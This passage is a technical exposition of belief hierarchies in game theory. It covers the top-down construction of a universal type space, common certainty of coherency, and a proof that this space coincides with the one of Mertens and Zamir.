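The limit can be zero even when every term is positive. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's beliefs first conflict at order 2 with probability 1/2, at order 3 with probability 1/4, at order 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability that his first n orders agree is then 1/2^(n−1), which is positive for every n. Each of Ann's finite-order beliefs is therefore compatible with Bob being coherent, but she assigns probability zero to his being coherent. Ann's own hierarchy is still coherent, because every measure on S × H_0 comes from a coherent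 hierarchy.

### A coherent player who doubts the other

This Ann is an extreme case of a gap in Proposition 1, which matches Ann's coherent hierarchies with beliefs about all of Bob's hierarchies, including incoherent ones. In a type structure, each of Bob's types must have a belief about S and Ann's types. An incoherent hierarchy determines no such belief, because no single measure has all the hierarchy's components as marginals. De Vito observes that a coherent type of Ann's therefore determines a belief about Bob's hierarchies, but not a belief about what Bob believes about her hierarchies.

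Changing Ann's third-order belief in the signal example, while keeping her first two orders, shows the gap. In the original example, her third-order belief pairs Bob's first-order belief of 0.8 with a second-order belief that assigns probability 0.8 to "state 1, and Ann at 1/2". In the changed example, it pairs the same first-order belief with a second-order belief that assigns only 0.3 to that event and 0.7 to "state 0, and Ann at 1/2". The case where Bob is at 0.2 is unchanged.

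| Bob's first-order probability of state 1 | Probability of state 1 in Bob's second-order belief | Ann's probability for this row and state 1 | Ann's probability for this row and state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If we ignore the second column, we recover Ann's second-order belief, so her first three orders are coherent. To fill in the remaining orders, we can choose any beliefs for Bob from order 3 upwards in each row. This gives two complete hierarchies for Bob, so Ann's four probabilities are now assigned to pairs of a state and a complete hierarchy. They form a measure on S × H_0, which by Proposition 1 corresponds to a coherent hierarchy for Ann. Her hierarchy is in H_1, but she gives probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 to the first row, where Bob is incoherent.

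In the first row, Bob's first two orders of belief conflict over whether the 60-cent ticket from the earlier example is worth buying. Ann has a well-defined opinion about Bob's hierarchy but cannot predict from it what he will do. Her coherency therefore does not help her much in a game where her best action depends on his.

The natural repair is to keep only those members of H_1 who are certain that the other player is coherent:

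H_2 = the hierarchies h in H_1 for which f(h) gives probability one to S × H_1.

Oyama states an equivalent condition order by order, requiring each of Ann's beliefs from the second order up to give probability one to the initial segments of coherent hierarchies. The Ann in the table fails this condition at the third order. Mertens and Zamir would also exclude her at that order, because the space on which they define her third-order belief has no incoherent points.

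### Doubts that appear only at higher orders

Restricting attention to H_2 leaves a similar gap. If Ann's hierarchy is in H_2, she is certain that Bob is coherent, but she may think that he is not certain that she is coherent.

We again take type a of the signal example and keep her first three orders. Ann's fourth-order belief concerns the state and Bob's first three orders, so the change has to be in Bob's third-order belief, which is about the state and Ann's first two orders. In the original example, Bob correctly pairs Ann's first-order 1/2 with her actual second-order belief. Here he instead pairs it with the incoherent table from before, whose marginal gives state 1 probability 0.7. After a signal of 1, he puts 0.8 on state 1 and 0.2 on state 0, each together with this conflicting pair. After a signal of 0, he swaps the two probabilities.

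Bob's own beliefs still agree with one another. After a signal of 1, his third-order belief, ignoring Ann's second-order belief, puts 0.8 on "state 1, and Ann at 1/2" and 0.2 on "state 0, and Ann at 1/2", which matches his second-order belief. His higher-order beliefs can be coherent too, by the same use of Proposition 1 as for Ann. Bob is therefore in H_1, but he is certain that Ann is incoherent, so he is not in H_2.

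Now let Ann put the usual probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on the four combinations of a state and one of these two hierarchies for Bob. Bob's first two orders are the same as in the original example, so Ann's first three orders are too. She first differs from type a at order four. She is certain that Bob is coherent, so she is in H_2. But she is also certain that he thinks she is not coherent, so she is not in H_3, whose members are certain that the other player is in H_2.

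The same construction works at every order. Suppose that two hierarchies for Bob agree with those of types b1 and b0, respectively, up to order k, and that both are in H_(k−1) but not in H_k. If Ann assigns them the probabilities that type a assigns to b1 and b0, her hierarchy agrees with type a's up to order k + 1 and is in H_k but not in H_(k+1). Bob's beliefs can then be built from Ann's hierarchy in the same way, which extends the argument by another order. The sets H_1, H_2, H_3, … are therefore all different, and a construction that stopped after finitely many removals would keep some players with doubts at higher orders.

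Such a doubt can first appear at an arbitrarily high order, but it must appear at some order. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* proves that a coherent hierarchy passes all the tests exactly when each of its beliefs, taken separately, is hereditarily coherent. If a coherent hierarchy fails, at least one of its beliefs puts positive probability on a conflict in Bob's beliefs, in what he thinks Ann believes, or further along the chain.

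### Closing the model

The general definition continues the pattern. For k ≥ 2,

H_k = the hierarchies h in H_1 for which f(h) gives probability one to S × H_(k−1),

and H is the intersection of H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on. A player in H is coherent, is certain that the other player is, is certain that the other is certain of it, and so on through every order. Brandenburger and Dekel call this common knowledge of coherency, using "knowledge" for belief with probability one.

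The definition makes sense only if each S × H_(k−1) is an event to which f(h) assigns a probability, and it is one because all the sets are closed. If a sequence of measures converges weakly and each measure gives probability one to a closed set, the limit does too. Since f is continuous, H_k is therefore closed whenever H_(k−1) is. The sets are also nested. H_2 is a subset of H_1 by definition. If H_k is a subset of H_(k−1), then a player who is certain that the other's hierarchy is in H_k is also certain that it is in H_(k−1), so H_(k+1) is a subset of H_k.

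Proposition 2 states that f, restricted to H, is a homeomorphism from H onto Δ(S × H). This holds whether or not one thinks that common certainty of coherency is a substantive assumption about the players. The main part of the proof is to show that

H = the hierarchies h in H_1 for which f(h) gives probability one to S × H.

Suppose first that Ann is in H. Then for every k she is in H_{k+1}, so she gives probability one to Bob being in H_k. Since there are countably many of these events, she also gives probability one to all of them holding together, and so to Bob being in H. Conversely, suppose that Ann is in H_1 and gives probability one to Bob being in H. Since H is contained in every H_k, she gives probability one to Bob being in H_k for every k. She is therefore in every H_k herself, and so in H.

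The rest follows from Proposition 1, by which every measure on S × H_0 is f(h) for exactly one h in H_1. By the equality just proved, h belongs to H exactly when f(h) gives probability one to S × H. Such a measure can be treated as a measure on S × H, because everything outside S × H has probability zero. This gives the correspondence between H and Δ(S × H), which is continuous in both directions because f is.

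Bob's hierarchies in Proposition 2 come from the same set as Ann's, so H is a set of types in Harsanyi's sense, with the restriction of f as the belief map for both players. This map takes the hierarchy of type a back to the beliefs she started with: 0.4 on state 1 with the hierarchy of b1, 0.1 on state 0 with the same hierarchy, and so on. Mertens and Zamir's T satisfies the same equation for two players, T = Δ(S × T), but this alone does not prove that T and H are the same set.

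### The role of countable additivity

The second proposition depends on the step from Ann being certain that Bob is in each H_k to her being certain that he is in all of them. Let F_k be the event that Bob is outside H_k. Ann gives each F_k probability zero. Bob is outside H if at least one F_k occurs, and by countable additivity the probability of this is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.

This step would fail if beliefs only had to be finitely additive. There is a hierarchy for Bob that is in H_1 but not H_2, another that is in H_2 but not H_3, and so on. We can list one such hierarchy for each k. A finitely additive belief can give probability one to the whole list but zero to every entry, like a lottery with a ticket for every whole number where each ticket has zero chance of winning. If Ann has this belief, she gives probability zero to the first k − 1 entries together, so she is certain that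 Bob is in H_k, for every k. But no hierarchy on the list is in H, so she is also certain that he is outside H. She would pass all of the infinitely many tests, and the model would still not be closed. A countably additive belief cannot have this form, because the probabilities of the entries must add up to the probability of the list.

It also matters that Ann's belief is the same in every test. By contrast, eliminating strategies that are never a best response can require further rounds even after infinitely many. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* credits this observation to Lipman and describes a family of games that require these further rounds. In one of them, the players choose from two copies of the whole numbers, 0, 1, 2, … and 0′, 1′, 2′, …, where every number in the second copy ranks above every number in the first. A player gets 1 for choosing the higher-ranked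 number and 0 otherwise.

The first round eliminates 0, which never wins. The second eliminates 1, which then has nothing left to beat, and later rounds eliminate the rest of the first copy in the same way. The choice 0′ survives all these rounds, since after n of them it is a best response to the belief that the other player chooses n. But once the entire first copy is gone, 0′ cannot beat anything either, and one more round eliminates it. No single belief would have justified 0′ in all the earlier rounds, whereas Ann's hierarchy fixes one measure f(h) at the outset. If that measure passes the test for every k, it also passes the test for H, so no further round is necessary.

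### Whether anything is left in H

Nested nonempty sets can have an empty intersection. If the players in the number game choose from the first copy only, infinitely many choices are left after every round, but none survives all the rounds. This cannot happen to the sets H_k if S is compact, because H_0 is then compact and nested nonempty closed subsets of a compact space always have a point in common. But Brandenburger and Dekel assume only that S is Polish.

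De Vito raises this objection in the 2010 thesis. If H were empty, Proposition 2 would still be true, since there are no probability measures on an empty set, but it would not describe any players. De Vito concludes that a proof using H_0 and its subsets is incomplete without compactness, and that a formal proof that a universal type space exists needs a sequence of finite-level spaces, as in Mertens and Zamir.

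The objection is correct about the proof of Proposition 2, but the remedy is much more complicated than necessary. To show that H is not empty, it is enough to give one member, as *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) does in two sentences for a related space. Suppose a state s is the only one. Each player then has only one possible belief at order 1, and therefore only one at every later order, so there is just one hierarchy. It belongs to every H_k, and still does when the other states are added back. This is the hierarchy of a player for whom it is commonly certain that the state is s. Heifetz used the same example for his own space in 1993.

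The signal example would work equally well. Types a, b1 and b0 all have coherent hierarchies, and each is certain that the other player's hierarchy is one of these three. If all three are in H_(k−1), then all three are in H_k, so by induction they are in H.

### What the method requires

The proofs use two facts about beliefs, apart from the closedness that makes every H_k an event:

- A coherent sequence of beliefs extends to exactly one measure on the infinite product. This gives Proposition 1, and it is where the topology of S comes in.
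- A player who is certain of each of countably many events is certain that they all occur. This gives Proposition 2.

Neither fact depends on the number of players. With three or more, Ann's beliefs are about S and the hierarchies of all the other players, and the proofs change only in notation. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* extends the method to a population of players. Ann's beliefs there are about the state and the distribution of hierarchies in the population, such as the share of people who think state 1 more likely than not, because it would make little sense for her to have a separate belief about each of the others.

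In that setting, the construction uses each of the two facts twice. The extension theorem first combines the distributions of finite-order beliefs in the population into one distribution of complete hierarchies. It then combines Ann's beliefs about such distributions into a single measure. Countable additivity is also needed twice. Suppose Ann is certain, for every k, that the share of people whose hierarchies fail the kth test is zero. Because her belief is countably additive, she is then certain that this holds for all k together. For the share who fail at least one test to be zero as well, the population distribution must also be countably additive. C denotes the players' observable characteristics, whose distribution is fixed. The resulting set of hierarchies T_∞ corresponds one to one, and continuously in both directions, to the beliefs about S and the joint distribution of C and T_∞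 in the population.

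## Common certainty of coherency as an assumption about the players

The top-down construction removes every player who, at some order, doubts that everyone is coherent. One can see this as a claim about what people believe or as a side effect of representing beliefs by types.

Whether Ann passes the tests depends only on her own beliefs. In the signal example, type a is in H whatever Bob actually believes. Suppose he is incoherent, and gives state 1 probability 0.8 at order 1 but 0.3 at order 2. Ann is then wrong about him, but she is still certain that he is coherent, certain that he is certain that she is, and so on.

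### Coherency, knowledge and rationality

A player can be coherent and still not belong to H, as the players who doubted Bob's coherency showed. Belonging to H requires certainty rather than knowledge in the everyday sense, even though Brandenburger and Dekel use the word "knowledge". Fukuda (2024), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, distinguishes knowledge from belief by the Truth Axiom, which allows a player to know only what is true. Certainty doesn't satisfy this axiom, so a player in H can be certain that the state is 1 when it is 0. If both players are in H, however, the distinction disappears for coherency, because both are coherent and their certainty about it is correct.

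Certainty is also weaker than ruling something out. If Ann thinks that Bob's probability for state 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she is certain that it isn't exactly 0.5, even though it could be 0.5. Similarly, a player in H gives probability zero to Bob being incoherent, but incoherent hierarchies still belong to the space H_0 over which Brandenburger and Dekel define her belief.

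Coherency also differs from rationality, which concerns how a player's actions fit her beliefs. Suppose Bob can take or leave a dollar on the table, and Ann wins a prize if she guesses which he will do. The two states of nature are that he takes it and that he leaves it. A player for whom it is commonly certain that Bob will leave the dollar has a hierarchy in H. If Ann is such a player, her best choice is to guess "leave". Common certainty that both players are rational and want money would exclude her belief, but common certainty of coherency does not. Rationality does depend on coherency, however, because an action is rational if it is best given the player's belief, and an incoherent player has no single belief by which to judge it.

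### Types satisfy the condition automatically

Anyone who uses types already assumes common certainty of coherency. As the unfolding of types showed, every type is coherent and is certain that the other player is coherent. Since this holds for every type, each type is also certain that the other player is certain of its coherency, and so on at every order. Oyama concludes that the hierarchies from any type structure with Polish type sets and continuous belief maps form a belief-closed subspace of the universal type space.

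The mail game, which Oyama uses as an example, has infinitely many types, one for each number of messages a player's computer can have sent. The players never become commonly certain that the state is 1, however many messages get through, but they are commonly certain of coherency before anyone sends a message.

The same induction shows that no weaker condition is enough. If the members of a set of coherent hierarchies are all certain that the other player's hierarchy is in the set, then they are certain that the other player is coherent, so they are in H_2. They are then certain that the other player is in H_2, so they are in H_3, and so on. The set is therefore contained in H, which means H is the largest closed model that can be built from coherent hierarchies.

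Common certainty of coherency follows from Harsanyi's decision to give each type one belief about the other players' types. This is a strong reason for an economist not to worry about adding the condition to a model that already has types, but it is not evidence that people satisfy the condition.

### The players it excludes

Roy and Pacuit (2013), in *Substantive assumptions in interaction*, call an assumption substantive if it is contingent and concerns what players know and believe about each other's choices and information. Whether common certainty of coherency is substantive in this sense depends on the hierarchies one starts with. It is contingent in H_1, where some coherent players satisfy it and others don't, but it can't fail in H or in any type structure. The argument from type structures therefore assumes the smaller set of possibilities from the outset.

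Starting from H_1 is reasonable, since Ann can be coherent and still think that Bob is incoherent. But there is no good way to keep her in the model if she does, because the incoherent hierarchies she considers possible for Bob determine no belief over S and Ann's types.

An economist could try to keep the muddled Bob in the model by choosing which of his beliefs he acts on, say the one that gives state 1 probability 0.8. If the economist then gives Bob a belief over S and Ann's types with that marginal on S, Bob becomes an ordinary type. Unfolding this type produces a coherent hierarchy in which he gives state 1 probability 0.8 at every order. The model no longer contains the conflict in his beliefs, so Ann has no reason to doubt his coherency.

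Mertens and Zamir exclude the same doubts without stating an assumption. Their spaces contain no incoherent points, so Ann cannot even consider incoherency. "Everyone is coherent" is true at every point of Y, and every measure on Y gives the whole space probability one. Common certainty of coherency then follows from what Fukuda calls Necessitation, the property that players believe whatever is true in every state. In the top-down construction, coherency is an event that can fail, so one can see what the assumption excludes.

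### Doubts about how far others reason

There is good evidence that people doubt one another's sophistication. In beauty-contest experiments, where participants try to guess a fraction of the average guess, some explained that they had worked out where unlimited reasoning would lead but did not expect everyone else to reason that way. Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, build a universal space that includes players with such doubts.

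They allow a hierarchy to stop at any order, called its depth. A player of depth 0 has no beliefs. A player of depth 1 has a belief about S, and a player of depth k has beliefs up to order k and thinks everyone else has depth below k. A player of infinite depth can have any belief about the others' depths. For example, Ann can have infinite depth and think Bob has depth 1 with probability 1/2, depth 2 with probability 1/4, depth 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

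Just adding the finite hierarchies to Mertens and Zamir's space would leave out this Ann, because no hierarchy in that space gives positive probability to a player who stops reasoning. At every order, Heifetz and Kets therefore include both hierarchies that stop and hierarchies that continue, and only then form the next order of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir's space is the part of the resulting space in which players have common belief that everyone reasons to infinite depth. Mertens and Zamir therefore make an assumption about depth as well as one about coherency.

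Heifetz and Kets relax only the assumption about depth. All players are still coherent, and none doubts that the others are. A shallow player is easier to accommodate than an incoherent one because a hierarchy that stops at order k still determines exactly one belief about S and the players of lower depth. The exception is a player of depth 0, who has no beliefs. One could also treat incoherent players as types without beliefs, but one would then have to stipulate how they act.

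Small doubts about depth can change which actions are rationalizable. In a global game, each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs before deciding whether to take an action that pays only if others take it too. Carlsson and van Damme show that such a game has a unique rationalizable action. Heifetz and Kets show that both actions can be rationalizable with the slightest "grain of naiveté". This can happen even if no player is naive, as long as players think that others think, after some number of such steps, that someone might have finite depth.

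They compare this with a result by Strzalecki, who found that the mail game can have several equilibria when players have finite depth. The argument against investing starts with a player who has received no message, and extending it to each additional message requires further orders of belief. It may therefore never reach a player who has received many messages but stops reasoning after a few orders.

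In this approach, players of finite depth always think that others are less sophisticated than themselves. Kets (2021) removes this limitation in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* by letting players differ in how finely they distinguish one another's types. In her example, Ann and Bob each have an attribute, either 1 or 2, and one of four types. The beliefs are the same for both players.

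| Type | Certain that the other player's attribute is | Certain that the other player's type is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

These are ordinary types with infinite hierarchies. Now suppose that neither player can distinguish the other's type 1 from type 2, or type 3 from type 4. Ann's type 1 is then certain only that Bob has type 1 or 2. Both of these types are certain that Ann's attribute is 1, so she still has a second-order belief. But Bob's type 1 is certain that Ann thinks his attribute is 1, while his type 2 is certain that she thinks it is 2. Ann doesn't assign separate probabilities to these two types, so she has no third-order belief. Every type in the example has depth 2, and none has to think that the other player has a lower depth.

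In Kets's setting, players of finite depth can have common belief. An event is common belief if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A second definition, usually equivalent, requires a public event, one that everyone believes whenever it occurs, which makes everyone believe the original event. Kets shows that the two definitions are not equivalent at finite depth. A public event can create common belief among players who could not follow a statement with 58 nested beliefs. By contrast, in the space of Heifetz and Kets, players of finite depth cannot have common knowledge of any nontrivial event.

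Kets proves that every hierarchy, whatever its depth, is represented by some type, so economists can still work with types without excluding any beliefs. But the greater flexibility also means that no type space contains all the others as belief-closed subsets. Finding which actions are rationalizable in every possible situation therefore requires considering all type spaces, whereas Heifetz and Kets provide a single space for their class of models.

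### Is the information structure commonly known?

The second half of Brandenburger and Dekel's paper concerns a puzzle about common knowledge. In Aumann's 1976 definition, each player has an information partition, which divides the possible states into cells. A player knows which cell contains the true state but not which state in that cell is the true one. She knows an event if it occurs at every state in her cell.

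In *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, Moscati (2007) illustrates the puzzle with an integer from 1 to 6. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. If the value is 1, Bob knows that it is at most 4, and he would also know this if it were 2. Ann knows that the value is 1 or 2, so by the definition she knows that Bob knows it is at most 4. The puzzle is how she could know this without knowing Bob's partition.

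Aumann argued that Ann's knowledge of Bob's partition is "not an assumption, but a 'theorem', a tautology". A state is supposed to describe everything relevant, including how each player gets information. If Ann is unsure about Bob's partition at some state, the model is incomplete, and one should split that state until each part specifies what Bob can observe.

Moscati objects that this may require an enormous number of splits. Even for two players and a variable with two possible values, the complete space has as many states as there are real numbers. A model with six states is therefore unlikely to be the complete description Aumann's argument requires, though the size of the complete space doesn't by itself refute him.

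Moscati reaches Aumann's conclusion in a different way. In the formal model, knowledge depends only on which states an event contains. "The value is at most 3" and "Bob knows that the value is at most 4" contain the same states, so Ann cannot know one without knowing the other. This follows from the definition, but Moscati admits that actual knowledge does not work this way. A real person in Ann's position could know that the value is at most 3 without knowing what Bob has observed.

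If Ann is unsure of Bob's partition, the model needs more states to represent her doubt. Suppose the die is fair and she thinks that, whatever the value, Bob is equally likely to have observed his cell or nothing at all. Each of the six states splits into two, one in which Bob is informed and one in which he is not. When the value is 1, Ann considers four states possible, because the value could be 1 or 2 and Bob could be informed or uninformed. Bob knows that the value is at most 4 in only two of these states, so Ann assigns probability 1/2 to his knowing it. Her doubt about Bob's partition is now an ordinary belief about which state has occurred.

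If Bob is unsure whether Ann thinks he is informed with probability 1/2 or 0.9, the states have to be split again. Brandenburger and Dekel include the players' types in the description of a state, so that one state space covers all such doubts. The fixed map f assigns a complete belief to each type in H, so uncertainty about how Bob forms his beliefs is uncertainty about his type. They conclude that Aumann's assumption loses no generality once the state space includes the types, provided that there is common certainty of coherency. This condition is needed because an incoherent hierarchy would not determine what Bob believes at a state. Moscati accepts that type spaces can solve the problem for probabilistic beliefs.

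### Certainty of the model itself

In this solution, the players know which belief belongs to each type, but they needn't know one another's types. Aumann made a similar distinction in a 1999 paper. For Ann to "know" Bob's knowledge operator, she only has to understand what it means for Bob to know something. Moscati objects that this understanding is of little use in choosing an action. That is true of the understanding alone, but Ann's type also gives her probabilities for what Bob believes, and those can affect her choice.

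Fukuda proposes a stricter test. A type map is a function that assigns a player's beliefs to each state, and a player is certain of a function if, at every state, she is certain of its value there. By this test, a player is certain of her own type map if and only if she is certain of what she believes and of what she doesn't believe. The players are commonly certain of the model if and only if, whenever a player believes an event, it is common belief that she believes it. For probabilistic models, the test also covers beliefs held with any given probability.

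The signal example fails the test because Ann is unsure which of two beliefs Bob holds. The universal type space also fails because it contains the hierarchies from this example. Fukuda calls using a universal space an "informal solution" to the question of whether players are certain of the model. That description is fair, but failing the test is not a defect in a theory of incomplete information, because any model in which a player is unsure of another player's beliefs will fail it.

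Economists can also predict behaviour from common belief in rationality without requiring players to pass this test. Fukuda proves that if the players are logical and each is certain of her own strategy and type map, common belief in rationality leads to actions that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions. In the game with the dollar, Bob is certain of what he is doing, so he cannot leave the money and be certain that he is rational. Common belief in rationality therefore implies that he takes the dollar. Ann is certain that he is rational, so she guesses "take", even if she is unsure what he believes about her.

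## Why the two constructions give the same space

Mertens and Zamir's set of types T and Brandenburger and Dekel's set H satisfy the same equation. To prove that they are also the same set, we first have to write them in the same form, because Mertens and Zamir give players beliefs about their own beliefs and Brandenburger and Dekel do not.

### Removing a player's beliefs about herself

In the signal example, Ann's second-order belief in Mertens and Zamir's space concerns triples consisting of the state, her own first-order belief and Bob's. It gives probability 0.4 to (1, 0.5, 0.8), 0.1 to (0, 0.5, 0.8), 0.1 to (1, 0.5, 0.2) and 0.4 to (0, 0.5, 0.2). The middle entry is always 0.5 because condition (b) makes her certain of her own belief. If we delete it, we get the earlier table of her second-order belief. Anyone who knows her first-order belief can put the entry back.

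The same works at every order. Let C_1 = Δ(S), and for n ≥ 1 let C_(n+1) be the set of sequences (μ_1, …, μ_(n+1)) such that

- (μ_1, …, μ_n) is in C_n;
- μ_(n+1) has μ_n as its marginal on X_(n−1);
- μ_(n+1) gives probability one to S × C_n.

These sets contain no beliefs about a player's own beliefs. We show by induction that the points of Y_n correspond one to one with those of S × C_n × C_n, where the first C_n is for Ann's beliefs and the second is for Bob's. For n = 1, the two spaces are identical.

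Suppose the correspondence holds for n. Ann's next belief in Mertens and Zamir's construction is then a measure on S × C_n × C_n. Condition (b) makes her certain of her own belief of order n, and condition (a) preserves her earlier certainty about her lower orders. Her new belief therefore puts all its weight on her actual beliefs (μ_1, …, μ_n), so its marginal μ_(n+1) on the state and Bob's beliefs determines it. By condition (a), the marginal of μ_(n+1) on X_(n−1) is μ_n, so (μ_1, …, μ_(n+1)) is in C_(n+1). Conversely, taking any sequence in C_(n+1) and making Ann certain of her own lower orders gives a belief that satisfies (a) and (b). Neither condition connects Ann's beliefs with Bob's or with the true state, so Y_(n+1) corresponds to S × C_(n+1) × C_(n+1).

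The correspondence is continuous in both directions. Mertens and Zamir remove the extra coordinates only once, in the infinite space, when they prove that T = Δ(S × T^(n−1)). Let C be the set of infinite sequences whose initial segments all lie in the sets C_n. Then T corresponds to C, and it remains to check whether C = H.

### The two inclusions

Let h = (μ_1, μ_2, …) be a coherent belief hierarchy for Ann, and let f(h) be the measure on S × H_0 that has all her beliefs as marginals. For any event about the state and Bob's first n orders of belief, f(h) and μ_(n+1) give the same probability. Both halves of the proof use this fact.

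**C is contained in H.** Let h be in C. Each belief in h has the preceding one as its marginal, so h is coherent and belongs to H_1. For every n, μ_(n+1) gives probability one to S × C_n, so f(h) gives probability one to the event that Bob's first n orders are in C_n. By countable additivity, f(h) gives probability one to the intersection of these events, which is S × C.

Suppose that C is contained in H_(k−1), as we have just shown for k = 2. Every h in C gives probability one to Bob's hierarchy being in C, and so to its being in H_(k−1). So h is in H_k. By induction, C is contained in every H_k, and therefore in H.

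**H is contained in C.** We show that if h is in H_k, then its first k + 1 orders are in C_(k+1). If h is in H_1, it is coherent, so μ_2 has μ_1 as its marginal. The only other requirement for C_2 is that μ_2 give probability one to S × C_1, and this holds because S × C_1 is all of X_1.

Suppose the claim holds for k, and let h be in H_(k+1). Since H_(k+1) is contained in H_k, the first k + 1 orders of h are in C_(k+1). Because h is coherent, μ_(k+2) has μ_(k+1) as its marginal. We still need to show that μ_(k+2) gives probability one to S × C_(k+1). By the definition of H_(k+1), f(h) gives probability one to Bob's hierarchy being in H_k. By the induction hypothesis, every such hierarchy has its first k + 1 orders in C_(k+1). So f(h), and therefore μ_(k+2), gives probability one to Bob's first k + 1 orders being in C_(k+1). The first k + 2 orders of h are therefore in C_(k+2). A hierarchy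 in H is in every H_k, so all its initial segments are in the sets C_n, and it belongs to C.

The two sets also have the same topology, since both inherit it from the product H_0. Both constructions assign each hierarchy the same belief about S and the other player's hierarchies, because only one measure has the marginals that the hierarchy specifies. The two constructions therefore give the same type structure.

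De Vito, who knew of no earlier proof of this equivalence, writes out the first inclusion in the 2010 thesis and then concludes that the sets are equal because the sets H_k are decreasing. The conclusion is correct, but proving it requires the second induction, because decreasing sets can all contain a given set and still have a larger intersection. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 + 1/k decrease and all contain the interval from 0 to 1/2, but their intersection is the interval from 0 to 1.

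### When each construction removes a player

The two constructions end with the same hierarchies but remove the others at different stages. The table gives some examples. In each, Ann's hierarchy has only the defect described.

| Ann's hierarchy | First top-down set that excludes her | Order at which the bottom-up construction excludes her |
|---|---|---|
| Her own first two orders conflict | H_1 | 2 |
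| Her own beliefs first conflict at order 100 | H_1 | 100 |
| She thinks Bob's first two orders may conflict | H_2 | 3 |
| She thinks Bob's beliefs may first conflict at order 100 | H_2 | 101 |
| She thinks Bob may think that her first two orders conflict | H_3 | 4 |

The top-down construction sorts players by whose beliefs conflict, whether Ann's own, Bob's as she imagines them, or hers as she imagines that he imagines them. At each stage it checks all orders at once. The bottom-up construction goes order by order and checks every kind of conflict that can appear at each one. A conflict involves at least two orders of belief, and each "she thinks that he thinks" adds one more. A player who is in H_k but not in H_(k+1) can therefore survive the bottom-up construction at least to order k + 1. She may survive much longer, as the fourth row shows, so no fixed number of bottom-up steps removes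 every player that the first top-down step removes.

In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Stuart Zoble translates each top-down step exactly into conditions on finite-order beliefs. Let M_1 be the set of beliefs of any order that give probability one to coherent sequences. Let M_2 be the set of beliefs that give probability one to coherent sequences of beliefs in M_1, and so on. Then H_(k+1) consists of the coherent hierarchies whose beliefs are all in M_k.

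A belief that belongs to every M_k is hereditarily coherent. The set C_n consists of the coherent sequences of n such beliefs. Zoble's Lemma 4.5 shows that H consists of the coherent sequences of hereditarily coherent beliefs, which is the same as saying that C = H.

For a belief of a given order, only finitely many of the sets M_k matter. First- and second-order beliefs belong to all of them, because they are not about any pair of beliefs that could conflict. A third-order belief is therefore in all of them if it is in M_1, and a fourth-order belief is in all of them if it is in M_1 and M_2. Common certainty of coherency consists of infinitely many statements, but one can check each order of a hierarchy in finitely many steps.

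### Extending a finite list of beliefs to a type

The hierarchy expressing common certainty of a single state s* shows that H is not empty, whether or not S is compact. De Vito's level-by-level proof also shows that every sequence in C_n is the beginning of some type in H. An economist who specifies Ann's beliefs up to the third order and checks that they are in C_3 can therefore be sure that some type in H has those beliefs.

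For compact S, the two constructions give the same space by Mertens and Zamir's Proposition 2.10. Their proof can fail if S is not compact, because the functional obtained from the Hahn-Banach theorem may not correspond to any countably additive measure.

In *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, Heifetz uses an explicit continuous map, instead of the Hahn-Banach theorem, to supply the missing belief for every point at once. Fix a state s_0. The map F_1 sends each state s to the pair made up of s and Bob's certainty of s_0. Ann's first-order belief is extended by moving the probability she gives to each s to the pair F_1(s). She keeps her beliefs about the state and is now certain that Bob is certain of s_0.

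This rule also turns any first-order belief of Bob's into a second-order belief. The map F_2 takes each pair of a state and a first-order belief for Bob and adds the second-order belief the rule gives him, making a triple. Moving the probabilities in Ann's second-order belief along F_2 gives her a third-order belief, and the construction continues in the same way.

In the signal example with s_0 = 1, we start from Ann's original second-order belief. When Bob's first-order belief is 0.8, the rule gives him a second-order belief with probability 0.8 on "state 1, and Ann is certain of state 1" and 0.2 on "state 0, and Ann is certain of state 1". When his first-order belief is 0.2, these two probabilities are swapped. Ann's four probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 stay the same, but each now applies to a state together with Bob's first two orders of belief. The resulting third-order belief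 differs from that of type a, who knows that Bob believes her first-order belief is 1/2, but it is coherent, and so are all of Bob's beliefs in it.

If we apply F_k to a point and then drop the coordinate it added, we get the original point back. Ann's new belief therefore has her previous belief as its marginal. The new belief is also a Radon measure if the previous one was, because a continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets.

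The top-down construction can give the same result. Let h* be any member of H, such as the hierarchy that represents common certainty of s*. Given Ann's first-order belief μ_1, consider the measure on S × H under which the state has distribution μ_1 and Bob's hierarchy is always h*. By Proposition 2, some type in H has this measure as its belief, and that type's first-order belief is μ_1. This gives a continuous rule that assigns a complete type to every first-order belief.

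We extend a second-order belief by replacing each of Bob's first-order beliefs with the complete type that the rule assigns to it and applying Proposition 2 again. Repeating this argument covers every C_n. So both constructions give the extension theorem. Mertens and Zamir prove it while building the universal space from the bottom up, whereas Brandenburger and Dekel's approach yields it afterwards, starting from one member of H. Heifetz includes the theorem mainly for its aesthetic appeal.

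### Compact, Polish and Hausdorff spaces of states

The proof that C = H uses countable additivity, the fact that the relevant sets are closed, and the extension of a coherent hierarchy to a single measure. It works whether S is compact or Polish. The two original papers make different assumptions about S, however, and S meets both only if it is compact and metrizable, as finite sets and the interval [0, 1] are.

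| Work | States of nature | Beliefs | Order of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and Zamir (1985) | Compact | Radon, after the correction | Bottom-up |
| Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) | Polish | All Borel probability measures, which are Radon here | Top-down |
| Heifetz (1993) | Hausdorff | Radon | Bottom-up |
| De Vito (2010) | Hausdorff | Radon | Top-down, with a bottom-up proof that H is not empty |

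*Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* lists works by Brandenburger and Dekel, by Heifetz, and by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir (1994) as relaxing the original topological assumption. De Vito describes the last two as generalizations of the bottom-up approach.

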